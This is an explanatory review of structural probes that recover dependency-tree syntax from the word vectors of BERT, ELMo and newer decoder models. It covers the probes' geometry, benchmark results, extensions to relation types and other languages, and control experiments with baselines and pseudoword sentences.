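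Coenen and colleagues also show that 2 is the smallest exponent that works for every tree. With an exponent of 1.5, for example, a word can't have five neighbours. The neighbours would have to be 2^(1/1.5), or about 1.587, apart, but among any five points at distance 1 from a centre, at least two are no more than √2.5, or about 1.581, apart. Exponents above 2 also work for every tree, which follows from a result that Schoenberg published in 1937. Squaring produces a geometry that is easy to describe, but Coenen and colleagues know of no simple description of the shapes that higher exponents produce.

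The theorem shows that a network could arrange its vectors this way, but not why training would lead to it. Coenen and colleagues make the idea more plausible with a random version of the construction, in which each word's position is its governor's position plus a random vector. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so the squared distances approximately match the tree distances. A network could build such a tree link by link, without coordinating the directions across the whole sentence. It would still have to identify each word's governor, which is the hard part of parsing.

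Coenen and colleagues applied Hewitt and Manning's transformation to layer 16 of BERT-large and averaged the squared length of the links for each grammatical relation. In the ideal case, every average would be 1, but they ranged from about 1.2 to 2.5. Coenen and colleagues suggest that BERT's syntax may have a quantitative side that ordinary dependency grammar lacks. The variation could also come from the way the probe is fitted. A 20-word sentence has 190 pairs of words but only 19 links, so errors in the lengths of the links add little to the probe's total error if the other pairs fit well.

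The spanning tree can also include relations with long links, because a long link can still be the shortest connection available to a word. Fixed expressions such as "as well as" had some of the longest links in BERT-large, yet *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* reports that they are among the relations that the probe recovers best in BERT-base.

### Depth and direction

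The distance probe can't tell which of two linked words governs the other. Hewitt and Manning get this information from depth, the number of links between a word and the root. In the example, "chased" has depth 0, "dog" and "cat" have depth 1, and the remaining words have depth 2. These are also the squared lengths in the table. A second probe therefore fits a matrix B so that the squared length of each transformed vector matches the word's depth:

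min_B Σ_s (1/|s|) Σ_i | depth(w_i) − ‖Bh_i‖² |

Hewitt and Manning fit separate matrices for distance and depth, although one matrix could ideally handle both. Accurate distances don't guarantee accurate depths, because adding the same vector to every word vector in a sentence changes their lengths but not the distances between them. The depth probe therefore tests the separate claim that the root is near zero in every sentence and that words lie farther from zero the deeper they are in the tree.

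Hewitt and Manning scored the distance and depth probes separately. Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, later combined them into a parser that produces directed trees. They made the word with the smallest predicted depth the root and allowed links only from shallower words to deeper ones. Each link's score is its negative predicted distance, so the maximum spanning tree is the allowed tree with the smallest total predicted distance. Because the trees are directed, they could report UAS as well as UUAS.

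### Results on the Penn Treebank

Hewitt and Manning trained and tested their probes on the standard splits of the Penn Treebank. When BERT split a word into pieces, they averaged the pieces' vectors, and they ignored punctuation when scoring links and roots. They developed their hypotheses while studying recurrent models like ELMo, then applied them unchanged to BERT. The BERT results are more convincing because they didn't design the method to fit BERT.

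The table lists the scores for four baselines and four trained layers. The distance correlation is a rank correlation that measures how well the probe orders the other words in a sentence by their distance from a given word. The depth correlation is a rank correlation that measures how well the probe orders words by depth. Both are averages over sentences of 5 to 50 words. Root accuracy is the percentage of sentences in which the probe predicts the smallest depth for the root.

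| Representation | UUAS | Distance correlation | Root accuracy | Depth correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of neighbouring words | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 | 0.27 |
| ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 | 0.56 |
| Weighted averages of those vectors | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3 | 0.56 |
| Untrained recurrent layer over those vectors | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 | 0.75 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 | 0.87 |
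| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 | 0.87 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 | 0.88 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 | 90.1 | 0.89 |

The baselines contain information that would help a parser, but none of them should be able to parse. A model could match the chain's score of 48.9 just by recording word order, so word order alone can't explain a score of 80.

With ELMo's context-free vectors, the probe can rely only on word identity, for example by learning that "the" usually goes with a noun. This isn't enough for it to succeed, since it scores 26.8, far below the chain. One reason is that a word that occurs twice in a sentence has the same vector both times. The predicted distance between the two occurrences is therefore zero, so the spanning tree links them, which is nearly always wrong.

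The third baseline gives the probe some context by replacing each word's vector with a weighted average of all the vectors in the sentence. The weights halve with each step away from the word. This baseline improves on the chain by less than three points, so blending each word with its neighbours isn't enough either.

The untrained recurrent layer is the strongest baseline. It has the same number of dimensions as ELMo but random weights, so the probe can use only word identity and a random mixture of context. The probe still gets 59.8% of the links right, though Hewitt and Manning found that the resulting trees were mostly chains with simple deviations. On the best layer of BERT-large, it gets 82.5% right. Since the probe and the labels are the same in both cases, the difference must come from the representations.

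The depth results are also strong, but the baselines do better on some of these measures than they do on distance. The context-free vectors identify the root in 54.3% of sentences, presumably because the root is usually a verb and some verbs are more likely than others to be the main verb. BERT-large's 90.1% is therefore best compared with the untrained layer's 64.4% rather than the chain's 2.9%.

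The two measures rank the two layers of BERT-large differently. Layer 15 recovers more links, while layer 16 orders the distances slightly better. UUAS depends mainly on the shortest distances, since these determine the spanning tree, while the correlation uses every pair of words.

*Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* repeated the experiment in 2026 and found a slightly higher peak of 81.5 for BERT-base. The newer study used the treebank's development sentences, removed the treebank's special symbols and irregular spacing before running BERT, and also measured the vectors halfway through each layer. These changes could each have contributed to the difference. The best result came from the halfway point of layer 8, just after the attention step.

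In the same study, a version of RoBERTa trained on sentences with shuffled words scored at most 9.3. This is about chance level, since a random tree over 20 words gets 10% of the links right on average. The result suggests that a model has to be trained on ordered text before the probe can find trees in its vectors. But the score was almost equally low at every layer, including the input vectors, while Hewitt and Manning got 26.8 from ELMo vectors that contain no context. Something other than missing syntax may therefore explain part of the failure.

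*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that the probe is less accurate when the linked words are far apart or deeply nested.

### Layers and dimensions

The trees are easiest to recover from BERT's middle layers. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a review of research on BERT, reports that Hewitt and Manning reconstructed tree depth most successfully from layers 6 to 9 of 12 in BERT-base and layers 14 to 19 of 24 in BERT-large. *Syntax Representation in Word Embeddings and Neural Networks* (2020), another review, conjectures that the first layers mostly capture simple relations between neighbouring words and that the last layers specialize in the training task.

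In ELMo, the probe did better on the first recurrent layer than on the second. This doesn't prove that the first layer encodes more syntax, since Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech probes were also more accurate on the first layer but had higher selectivity on the second.

Hewitt and Manning also limited the number of dimensions left after the transformation. Scores stopped improving at 64 or 128 dimensions in all three models, although the original vectors have 768 or 1,024. The probe therefore needs only a fairly small part of the space, which fits the idea that most of a word's vector encodes other things.

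An exact Pythagorean embedding of the parse tree of a sentence with *n* words takes *n* − 1 dimensions, so 64 dimensions would be enough for any sentence of up to 65 words. The match with the probe's 64 dimensions could be a coincidence, because the probe has to use the same dimensions for every sentence and only approximates the trees.

Coenen and colleagues looked for evidence that syntax and meaning occupy different parts of BERT's vector space. They fitted another linear transformation that moved vectors for the same sense of a word closer together (for example, "die" meaning to stop living) and vectors for different senses further apart. They then multiplied its matrix by the syntax matrix. The singular values of the product fell towards zero faster than those of either matrix. They took this as a sign that the two transformations use perpendicular directions, but the evidence is weak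 because the product of two unrelated matrices often behaves this way.

### Why Hewitt and Manning tested such a strict claim

The reviewers of Hewitt and Manning's paper pointed out that one could train a probe to predict each word's governor, as an ordinary dependency parser does. Hewitt and Manning agreed that a deep neural probe would almost certainly parse more accurately, but they wanted to test the narrower claim that a single way of measuring distance, valid for the whole space, gives the tree distance between every pair of words.

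The structural probe has to meet a stricter requirement than a probe that predicts governors, which needs only enough information to pick out one word for each dependent. The structural probe also has to place "The" and "small" about four units apart, although neither governs the other. It applies the same B to every sentence, so it can't use one rule for questions and another for statements. If it succeeds, it describes specifically how the information is arranged, which a complex classifier does not.

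Distances also make the result depend less on disputed points of grammar. In "chased the cat from the room", linguists disagree about whether "from" governs "room" or "room" governs "from". A probe trained to predict governors has to follow one analysis or the other. Switching between them changes no tree distance by more than one, so a model's word vectors could reflect either analysis and still have roughly the right geometry.

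Tree distance may also help explain how language models handle grammar. Hewitt's blog post on the method, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, uses the sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". "Store" is much closer to "was" in the text than "chef" is, but "chef" is the subject. In the tree, "chef" is one link from "was" and "store" is four away. A model whose word vectors reflect these tree distances could make the verb agree with its subject by using the nearest noun in the tree.

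Hewitt tested the probe on four sentences with more and more plural nouns between a singular subject and its verb. The probe placed the subject and verb close together in all four, and the results were similar when he made the verb incorrectly plural. The trees contained other mistakes, including some in which "the" attached to a verb. Hewitt presents these examples as an illustration and leaves a systematic study to others. The examples also don't show that BERT uses the distances to choose the verb's form, because the verb was already in the text.

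If the probe had failed, BERT might still have encoded the trees in a form that no linear transformation could reveal. Later researchers relaxed different parts of the claim. *Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces* (2021) measured distances in a curved space, and White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, recovered more links with a non-linear version of the probe with the same number of parameters.

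### What the labels contribute

The distance probe learns from the tree distance between every pair of words in each training sentence (15 distances for the example sentence). It does not receive relation names or link directions. The depth probe receives one number per word. These numbers are enough to reconstruct the annotated trees, so training the probe uses essentially the same information as training a parser without relation names. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) describes its training data as the same trees, "just processed into pairwise distance matrices". *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) goes further and says that syntactic probes differ from dependency parsers mainly in the researcher's intent.

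The probe needs considerable supervision. The training part of the treebank has 800,466 links, excluding those to punctuation. A full matrix for BERT-base has 768 × 768 entries, or about 590,000, and even one limited to 64 dimensions has about 49,000. The simpler of the two probes that Clark and colleagues trained on attention weights had only 288 parameters.

B transforms each word's vector separately, and the predicted distance between two words depends only on their two vectors, so the probe has no direct access to the rest of the sentence. If it links "small" to "cat" in "The dog chased the small cat" because "small" comes just before "cat", the vectors must already encode that word order.

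The probe can, however, learn general facts about English from the labels and apply them to the vectors. If the vectors encode that one word is an adjective, that another is a noun and that the two are close together in the text, the probe can learn from the labels to put such words near each other. The rule connecting parts of speech and positions would then come from the treebank rather than the model. The baselines limit how much this can explain, but don't rule it out. Context-free vectors and an untrained layer contain less usable information about positions and parts of speech than BERT does, so the probe may have had less to combine.

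A comparison with other methods also suggests that the labels help. *Syntax Representation in Word Embeddings and Neural Networks* notes that supervised probes get relatively good results from the first and last layers of a model, where methods that build trees without supervision do worse. Supervision may help a probe find syntax that is present but not prominent in those layers, or assemble it from simpler information.

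Hewitt concludes in his blog post that probes can't show whether a model has learned syntax, only whether it encodes syntax "in a manner extractable by my probe". ELMo and BERT largely encode it this way, since a linear transformation fitted to one set of sentences recovers about four fifths of the parse-tree links in other sentences.

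## Extending the structural probe to relation types, other languages and larger models

The structural probe recovers which words are linked, but not how. In "The dog chased the small cat", it can place both "dog" and "cat" one unit from "chased", but these distances don't show which animal did the chasing. A full dependency tree also gives each link a direction and a type, such as subject, object or determiner. Later probes recover direction and type too, and are usually evaluated by the labeled attachment score (LAS), the percentage of words for which both the governor and the relation type are correct.

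### A classifier for relation types

Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank (2022), in *Probing for Labeled Dependency Trees*, introduced DepProbe, which adds a second matrix, L, to the structural probe's B. L turns each word's vector into a probability for each of 37 relation types:

p(r_i = k) = softmax(L h_i)_k

One vector is enough because each word has only one governor, and so only one relation to it. To build a tree, DepProbe starts with the word most likely to be the root and repeatedly adds the word closest to any word already in the tree. Links always point away from the root. If "chased" is the root, "dog" joins as its dependent, and "The" then joins as a dependent of "dog". Starting from the root replaces the depth probe that Kulmizev and colleagues used to find the direction of each link.

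Müller-Eberstein and colleagues tested DepProbe on multilingual BERT, a version of BERT trained on text in 104 languages. It averaged 60 LAS and 67 UAS over treebanks in 13 languages. A full parser that also retrained BERT scored 88 and 91, but it had 183 million trainable parameters, compared with DepProbe's 127,000.

DepProbe can help choose a treebank for training a parser when the target language has none. Its LAS across pairs of languages had a weighted rank correlation of 0.88 with the full parser's, so when DepProbe scores higher with one treebank than with another, the parser also scores higher with that treebank about 94% of the time.

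The relation labels are weaker evidence about BERT than the links are. L is an ordinary probing classifier, so it can learn from the treebank that "the" is a determiner, regardless of the sentence.

### Relation types as directions

Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024) introduced the Polar Probe in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*. They proposed that the distance between two word vectors encodes whether the words are linked, and that the direction from one to the other encodes the type of link.

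For each linked pair, let s be the difference between the two words' vectors. The probe fits a matrix B so that Bs points the same way for all links of one type and at right angles for links of different types:

L_A = average over pairs of links of (cos(Bs, Bs′) − δ)²

Here δ is 1 if the two links have the same type and 0 otherwise. The full objective is L_S + λL_A, where L_S is the structural probe's distance loss and λ is 10.

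To label a new link, the probe compares it with the average direction for each relation type and picks the type with the largest absolute cosine. The sign of the cosine shows which word is the governor. Suppose subjects point along (1, 0, 0) from governor to dependent, and the transformed difference between "dog" and "chased" is (0.9, 0.1, 0.2). The cosine is 0.97, so "dog" is the subject of "chased". Subtracting in the opposite order gives −0.97, which indicates the same relation, with the difference running from dependent to governor.

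The probe has to compromise between the two parts of its objective, because they can't both be satisfied exactly. In the perfect embedding of a tree, every link has its own perpendicular direction. If the links to the two determiners in the example sentence share a direction instead, the squared distance between "The" and "the" falls from 4 to 2. The spanning tree is still correct, because the linked words remain closest. But in "small black cat", both adjectives would be at the same point, and the spanning tree would link them to each other.

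Diego-Simón and colleagues trained the probe on the English Web Treebank, a collection of blogs, emails, reviews and other web text. Despite the compromise, its UUAS was about the same as the structural probe's. In Llama 2 7B, its LAS was about 90% higher than the structural probe's across layers. Scores stopped improving at about 128 dimensions.

They also measured how often two links of the same type pointed in more similar directions than two links of different types. The Polar Probe scored 95%, where chance is 50%. The structural probe scored 74%, less than the 80% for the models' raw vectors without a probe. They suggest the raw vectors probably scored high because words with the same part of speech have similar vectors, so noun-minus-determiner differences resemble one another in any sentence.

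A Polar Probe trained on a randomly initialized model scored 50%. This shows that the probe needs a trained model, but not that the model must analyse sentences. A stricter baseline would keep the trained word vectors and randomize only the layers above them, since word identity alone reveals many relation types.

Like the structural probe, the Polar Probe learns from annotated trees, but it also needs relation labels. Diego-Simón and colleagues list this and the English-only testing as limitations. *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (2026) applies the method to texts that describe where objects are, with relations such as "left of" in place of grammatical ones such as subject and object.

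### One transformation for many languages

If a probe learns rules of English from its labels, it should do badly on other languages. *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* (Chi, Hewitt and Manning, 2020) tested this in 11 languages, all annotated under Universal Dependencies, which uses the same relation types for every language. The table gives UUAS. The untrained model keeps multilingual BERT's word and position embeddings but has random weights in its attention layers.

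| Representation and training data | Average of 11 languages | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT, same language | 76.8 | 80.1 | 66.3 |
| Multilingual BERT, all 11 languages | 74.1 | 75.9 | 57.8 |
| Multilingual BERT, the other ten languages | 70.4 | 68.9 | 51.3 |
| Multilingual BERT, best single other language | 68.5 | 65.4 | 51.1 |
| Untrained model | 52.9 | 57.4 | 41.1 |
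| Chain of neighbouring words | 47.9 | 41.5 | 44.2 |

A probe that had never seen the test language improved on the stronger baseline by about 70% as much as a probe trained on that language. Multilingual BERT therefore seems to represent syntax similarly across languages, though much less so for Chinese. Transfer was also better between languages whose probes used more similar subspaces. Chi and colleagues couldn't rule out that shared word pieces explain some of the transfer, but it also occurred between languages that share few of them.

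They also tested whether transfer depends on word order. French puts some adjectives before the noun and others after it. Probes trained on languages that nearly always put adjectives first recovered 84.3% of the links to French adjectives before the noun and 86.2% of the links to those after it. So the probes had not learned a rule that depends on which word comes first. But the distance between two words is the same in both directions, so a rule that links any adjective to a neighbouring noun would also pass this test.

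### Relation types the probe never saw

Chi and colleagues' other main result comes closer to unsupervised discovery. Using the structural probe's transformation, which had learned only from tree distances, they computed the difference between the transformed vectors of each governor and its dependent. They then plotted the differences for 100,000 links with t-SNE, a method that draws high-dimensional data in two dimensions and is designed to keep close points together.

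The links formed clusters that largely matched the relation types of Universal Dependencies. Subjects and direct objects, for example, formed separate clusters. Links of the same type from different languages fell into the same cluster. The probe was trained without relation labels, so it could not have memorized these categories.

The clusters can also differ from the annotation, which a classifier trained on fixed labels can't reveal. Multilingual BERT separated adjectives before the noun from adjectives after it, and split determiners into definite articles, indefinite articles, possessives and demonstratives, but it grouped indirect objects with direct ones. Some distinctions followed word order more than grammar. For example, phrases such as "in the morning" tended to cluster with subjects when they came near the start of a sentence and with objects elsewhere.

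The method is only partly unsupervised, because the treebank supplies the linked pairs and marks which word is the governor. But the clusters don't depend entirely on the probe, because the major groups were still visible when Chi and colleagues replaced its transformation with principal component analysis, which uses no labels. This fits the 80% that Diego-Simón and colleagues later got from raw vectors in other models.

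It is unclear how much the clusters show beyond parts of speech. Noun-minus-determiner differences could cluster even in a model that encodes word classes but not which noun each determiner belongs to. The separation of subjects from objects is better evidence of grammatical relations, since both are usually nouns linked to verbs, although word order could also contribute to it. In the untrained model, the clusters mostly reflected individual words, such as English "for" and French "pour".

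Chi and colleagues judged the match with Universal Dependencies by eye. Because t-SNE plots can change with their settings, they published several versions. The structural probe's low 74% score is consistent with the plots, because a type that splits into several clusters can be easy to see in a plot but score badly on a test that requires all its links to point the same way.

### Separate dimensions for syntax and word meaning

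Coenen and colleagues had suggested that BERT stores syntax and word meaning in perpendicular directions, but their evidence was weak. Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, tested the idea more directly. Any matrix B can be written as UDVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal matrices (rotations, possibly with a reflection) and D stretches or shrinks each axis. U has no effect on distances, so the squared distance becomes

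‖d ⊙ Vᵀ(h_i − h_j)‖²

Here d is a list of scaling factors, one for each axis, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The orthogonal structural probe learns V and d separately, so several tasks can share one V while each has its own d. Each task's d shows which axes that task uses.

Limisiewicz and Mareček trained such probes on BERT-large for dependency trees, word positions, randomly generated trees and WordNet, a database that places specific words below general ones, such as "dog" below "animal". In layer 16, the probe for dependency distances used 126 of the 1,024 axes and the probe for WordNet distances used 131. The two probes had no axes in common, although the training objective did not encourage this separation. Random selection would have given an overlap of about 16 axes.

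Dependency distance and word position shared 23 axes, compared with about 9 expected by chance. This makes sense because linked words are often close together. The separation of syntax from word meaning was weaker in the first layer and almost disappeared in the last. Limisiewicz and Mareček caution that this separation concerns two particular annotation schemes, and that syntax and word meaning could overlap under others.

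The new probe ordered dependency distances as well as the original, with correlations of 0.842 and 0.843. It memorized slightly less. On random trees in the training data, its correlations were 0.220 for distance and 0.136 for depth, compared with 0.242 and 0.206 for the original. Both probes can express the same distances, so this advantage must come from how training finds a solution.

### What the non-linear probe gained

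White and colleagues asked whether the structural probe misses syntax because it is linear. Their best alternative replaces the squared distance with

2 − 2 exp(−‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² / 2σ²)

where σ sets the scale. This is the distance that follows from a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, a standard similarity measure. They compared this probe with the linear one on the last layer of multilingual BERT.

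| Language | UUAS, linear | UUAS, RBF | Distance correlation, linear | Distance correlation, RBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 58.4 | 61.0 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| English | 58.0 | 62.8 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Finnish | 59.9 | 63.1 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Korean | 68.6 | 71.9 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Tamil | 48.5 | 57.0 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Turkish | 58.9 | 61.7 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

The RBF probe recovered more links in every language, but ordered the distances better in only three. White and colleagues conclude that BERT may encode part of its syntax non-linearly. They also note that the RBF formula resembles the one for attention weights, and speculate that this is why the probe works.

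The scores don't support the first conclusion. For a given B, the RBF distance rises with the linear distance. With σ = 1, for example, squared distances of 1, 2 and 3 become about 0.79, 1.26 and 1.55. The order of the distances stays the same, so a linear probe with the same B would build the same trees and get the same UUAS. The gain must come from a better B found in training. Since the RBF distance can't exceed 2, fitting distant pairs adds little, and training concentrates on close pairs, which matter most for the spanning tree. White and colleagues offer this focus on close pairs as a reason for the mixed correlations.

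Pal and Pawar (2024), in *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More*, could not reproduce this probe because they found it unclear how it computed distances. They designed their own version, which applies the non-linear function to each word separately. On the last layer of ordinary BERT, it scored 69.7 UUAS, against 66.7 for a linear probe. On BERT-large, the scores were 60.8 and 60.1. These gains are smaller, but the method is different.

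### Local structure before the whole sentence

*Derivational Probing* (2025) tests whether BERT builds small phrases first and then connects them, starts with the main verb and fills in the details, or does both at once. It does this by scoring parts of the syntax tree separately. In "The concert caused a major stir", the sentence-wide part consists of the verb's links to "concert" and "stir", and the local parts are the links inside "The concert" and "a major stir".

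For each part, the method computes an expected layer, the average layer at which its UUAS improves, weighted by the size of the improvement:

E = Σ ℓ · (S(ℓ) − S(ℓ − 1)) / Σ (S(ℓ) − S(ℓ − 1))

S(ℓ) is the UUAS of a structural probe that can use a weighted mixture of all layers up to ℓ. If S(ℓ) rises by 20 points at layer 1, 20 at layer 2 and 10 at layer 5, the expected layer is (20 × 1 + 20 × 2 + 10 × 5) / 50 = 2.2.

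On 50,000 single-clause sentences from Wikipedia, the sentence-wide part had the highest expected layer in both BERT-base and BERT-large. So BERT seems to build trees from the bottom up.

Distance in the text may explain part of this order. In the example, the verb's links span two positions on average, while the others span 1.3. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* finds that deeper layers are more likely to recover long links. Comparing local and sentence-wide links of the same length would show whether a link's place in the tree also matters.

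*Derivational Probing* also links timing to mistakes in subject–verb agreement, using sentences such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes". When the models preferred the wrong verb form, the sentence-wide part tended to form earlier than usual in BERT-base and later than usual in BERT-large. The proposed explanation is that there is a best time to connect the whole sentence. This is plausible, but the models made only 16 and 17 errors on 1,000 sentences, so the patterns could easily be due to chance.

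### Models that read from left to right

GPT-2, Llama and Mistral are decoder models, which process text from left to right, so a word's vector can reflect earlier words but not later ones. When a sentence begins with "The", BERT can adjust that word's vector to fit the noun that follows, while a decoder gives it the same vector in every such sentence. A decoder can still adjust the vectors of later words to fit the earlier ones, but it has less freedom than BERT in how it arranges the vectors relative to one another.

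Decoders did score lower when Diego-Simón and colleagues tested the Polar Probe on both kinds of model, using the English Web Treebank.

| Model | Reads | Layers | Best layer | LAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | Both directions | 24 | 16 | 70.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | Left to right | 32 | 16 | 62.9 |
| Mistral 7B | Left to right | 32 | 16 | 60.6 |

The reading direction is a likely reason for the gap, though the models also differ in training data and objective. Llama 2 7B doesn't close the gap even though it is about 20 times as large as BERT-large.

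In GPT-2, *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* found a peak of 77.6 UUAS on the Penn Treebank, halfway through layer 8 of 12. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, trained structural probes on 13 newer decoders from the Gemma 3, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. UUAS followed a similar profile across layers, rising to a plateau in the middle layers and then declining moderately, with peaks between 56 and 67 on the English Web Treebank. These peaks are not directly comparable with GPT-2's 77.6, which comes from a different treebank. But in GPT-J, a decoder with 6 billion parameters, the best score came before the middle, after layer 8 of 28.

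*Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs* (2026) added parse-tree information to Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B. Probe scores rose mainly in the lower and upper layers, perhaps because the middle layers already encoded much of that information.

The order in which trees emerge may differ more. *Derivational Probing* found that the local and sentence-wide parts of the tree had similar expected layers in GPT-2 small and medium, so these models seem to build both in parallel.

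The relations that are hard for BERT are mostly hard for decoders too. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* scored each of 42 relation types separately in BERT-base and four other models, including GPT-2 and GPT-J. In all five, accuracy fell steeply over the first few words of distance and then levelled off. In BERT-base, the average distance of a relation, the spread of its distances and the diversity of its governing words together explained 74% of the variation between relations. A relation's frequency mattered less. Adverbial clauses, as in "the cookies burned because I forgot them", were among the worst, although they were about as common in the treebank as some relations the probe recovered well.

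Chen and Chin also compared questions such as "What did she see him eat?", "What did she expect him to eat?" and "What did she think he ate?". The embedded subject ("him" or "he") is one link from its verb in all three. Yet compared with the "see" question, the probe placed the two words closer together in the "think" question and farther apart in the "expect" question, in all 13 models and at most layers. As with Chi and colleagues' clusters, the probe's training target, tree distance, can't directly explain the difference.

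Chen and Chin explain it with phases, the units in which sentences are built according to one theory of grammar. A simpler explanation would be that "he ate" looks like an ordinary subject and verb, while "to" separates the words in "him to eat". To test this, they left the words unchanged and replaced only the model's internal state at the main verb, for example swapping the state for "expect" with one for "think". The distance between the embedded subject and verb changed as predicted in both directions in 10 of the 13 models. So the wording of the embedded clause can't be the whole explanation, and the distance seems to depend partly on what kind of clause the main verb calls for. That would be grammatical information beyond the annotated distances, whether or not phases describe it correctly.

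## Control tests of what the structural probe measures

A structural probe's score depends on the language model, but also on the training objective, the test sentences and the annotation scheme behind the trees. Researchers have varied each of the last three while leaving the model unchanged, to examine what a successful probe relies on. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks instead measure how much a probe can memorize.

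### Training the same matrix as a parser

The structural probe fits its matrix B to the tree distance between every pair of words, but a parser only has to predict which words are linked. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* compares these two ways of training B, using the same distance formula and number of parameters for both.

The parser is a structured perceptron, a standard parsing method. If D_ij is the predicted distance between words *i* and *j*, its loss for a sentence is

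loss = Σ_(i,j) in T D_ij − Σ_(i,j) in T̂ D_ij

T is the annotated tree and T̂ is the minimum spanning tree of the current predictions. The loss is zero when the two trees match.

The probe in the earlier example predicts distances of 0.9 for small–cat, 1.1 for the–small and 1.3 for the–cat. The correct links, small–cat and the–cat, add up to 2.2, and the chosen links, small–cat and the–small, add up to 2.0. If the rest of the tree is right, the parser's loss is therefore 0.2, and it falls to zero as soon as the–cat becomes shorter than the–small. The structural probe's error on the same three pairs is 0.1 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.3. Most of it comes from "the" and "small", which aren't linked but should be 2 apart.

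The experiment used the last layer of multilingual BERT and treebanks in Arabic, Basque, Czech, English, Finnish, Japanese, Korean, Tamil and Turkish. The parser recovered more links than the structural probe in seven of the nine languages, leading by 11.1 UUAS points in English. But the probe had a higher distance correlation in all nine. The parser's correlations were especially low in Japanese and Arabic, possibly because those treebanks have longer sentences.

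The parser can do well on links and badly on distances because it can find the links just by making linked words near and other words far. Suppose it gives every linked pair in "The dog chased the small cat" a distance of 1 and every other pair a distance of 2. The spanning tree is perfect, so the UUAS is 100%. But "chased" and "small" are equally far from the first word, although their tree distances from it are 2 and 4. The distance correlation for that word is 0.73 instead of 1.

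The gap almost vanished when the comparison used distances counted along the links of each predicted tree, with the parser's correlation only 0.0006 higher on average. The parser's extra correct links hardly improved these distances, probably because one wrong link can move a whole branch to the wrong part of the tree.

The choice between UUAS and distance correlation should depend on the hypothesis being tested. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* tentatively recommends UUAS, because researchers understand it well and nobody had given a convincing reason to prefer distance correlation. But Hewitt and Manning's claim is about the distances between all pairs of words. An arrangement that only put linked words "near" each other and all other pairs "far" apart would contradict that claim, yet still get a perfect UUAS. Distance correlation is therefore the better test of their geometric claim, though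 UUAS is better for measuring how many links a linear transformation can recover.

A reviewer objected that training a probe on whole trees makes it impossible to tell whether it found the trees "organically", but the structural probe learns from the same trees.

The 11.1-point gain in English came from a new training objective, with no change to BERT and no extra parameters. A linear transformation can therefore recover more syntax than a structural probe's UUAS indicates. Comparing models by UUAS also makes little sense when their probes were trained with different objectives.

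### Sentences with invented words

A probe might link "dog" to "chased" without using any grammar, because dogs often chase things. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* tests this with pseudowords like those in Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky". English speakers can tell that "slithy" modifies "toves" without knowing what either word means.

The study trained probes on 9,444 ordinary sentences from the English Web Treebank. It replaced many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in the test sentences with pseudowords from a set of 1,361, given regular English endings. "The dog chased the small cat" could become "The prell glimmed the vonk cat". The function words and the annotated trees stayed the same.

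The models were the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. The perceptron parser's UUAS fell by an average of 15.4 points across the three. With BERT, it was still 20.4 points higher than that of a baseline that combined context-free word vectors with word positions.

The study scored the structural probe by distance correlation and compared it with a "majority" baseline, which ignores the words and builds a tree from the most common links in sentences of the same length. BERT's lead over this baseline fell 53%, from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's fell 77%, from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 from linking each word to its neighbour.

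The percentages make the falls look larger than they are because the models' leads over the baseline were small to begin with. The baseline has the same score on both sets of sentences, so each lead shrank by only as much as the model's correlation fell, which was 0.041 for BERT and 0.057 for RoBERTa.

The strength of the baseline is a reason for caution. If we ignore direction and relation types, a sentence of *n* words has n^(n−2) possible trees. That is only 125 for five words, and some of these trees are much more common than others. With directions and 36 relation types, a five-word sentence has more than a billion possible analyses, so guessing from common patterns would be much less successful.

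*Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* concludes that existing probes use clues from meaning and therefore don't isolate syntax. It draws no conclusion about how much syntax the models encode, because the probes were trained only on ordinary sentences and the weak results may be due to the probes rather than the models.

Even that conclusion is open to question, because pseudowords are unfamiliar to the language model too. A real word carries grammatical information as well as meaning. BERT was trained on many uses of "cat" as a noun, but it has to infer the word class of "vonk" from its ending and context.

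When a model split a word into pieces, the study used only the first piece's vector. This may have added to the problem, because models probably split pseudowords more often than real words. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its vector for the first piece of "glimmed" can't reflect a later piece containing "-ed", which may be one reason it did so badly.

### Nonsense made of familiar words

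Nonsense sentences made of real words avoid much of this difficulty. In *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models*, Arps, Samih and colleagues (2022) replaced a third or two thirds of the words in Penn Treebank sentences with words that occur elsewhere in the same grammatical context. Their classifiers for phrase structure still did well on all four models. But they replaced function words too, so some of the sentences were ungrammatical as well as meaningless, such as "Mr. Vinken is growth without Elsevier Hills, each Dutch publishing group".

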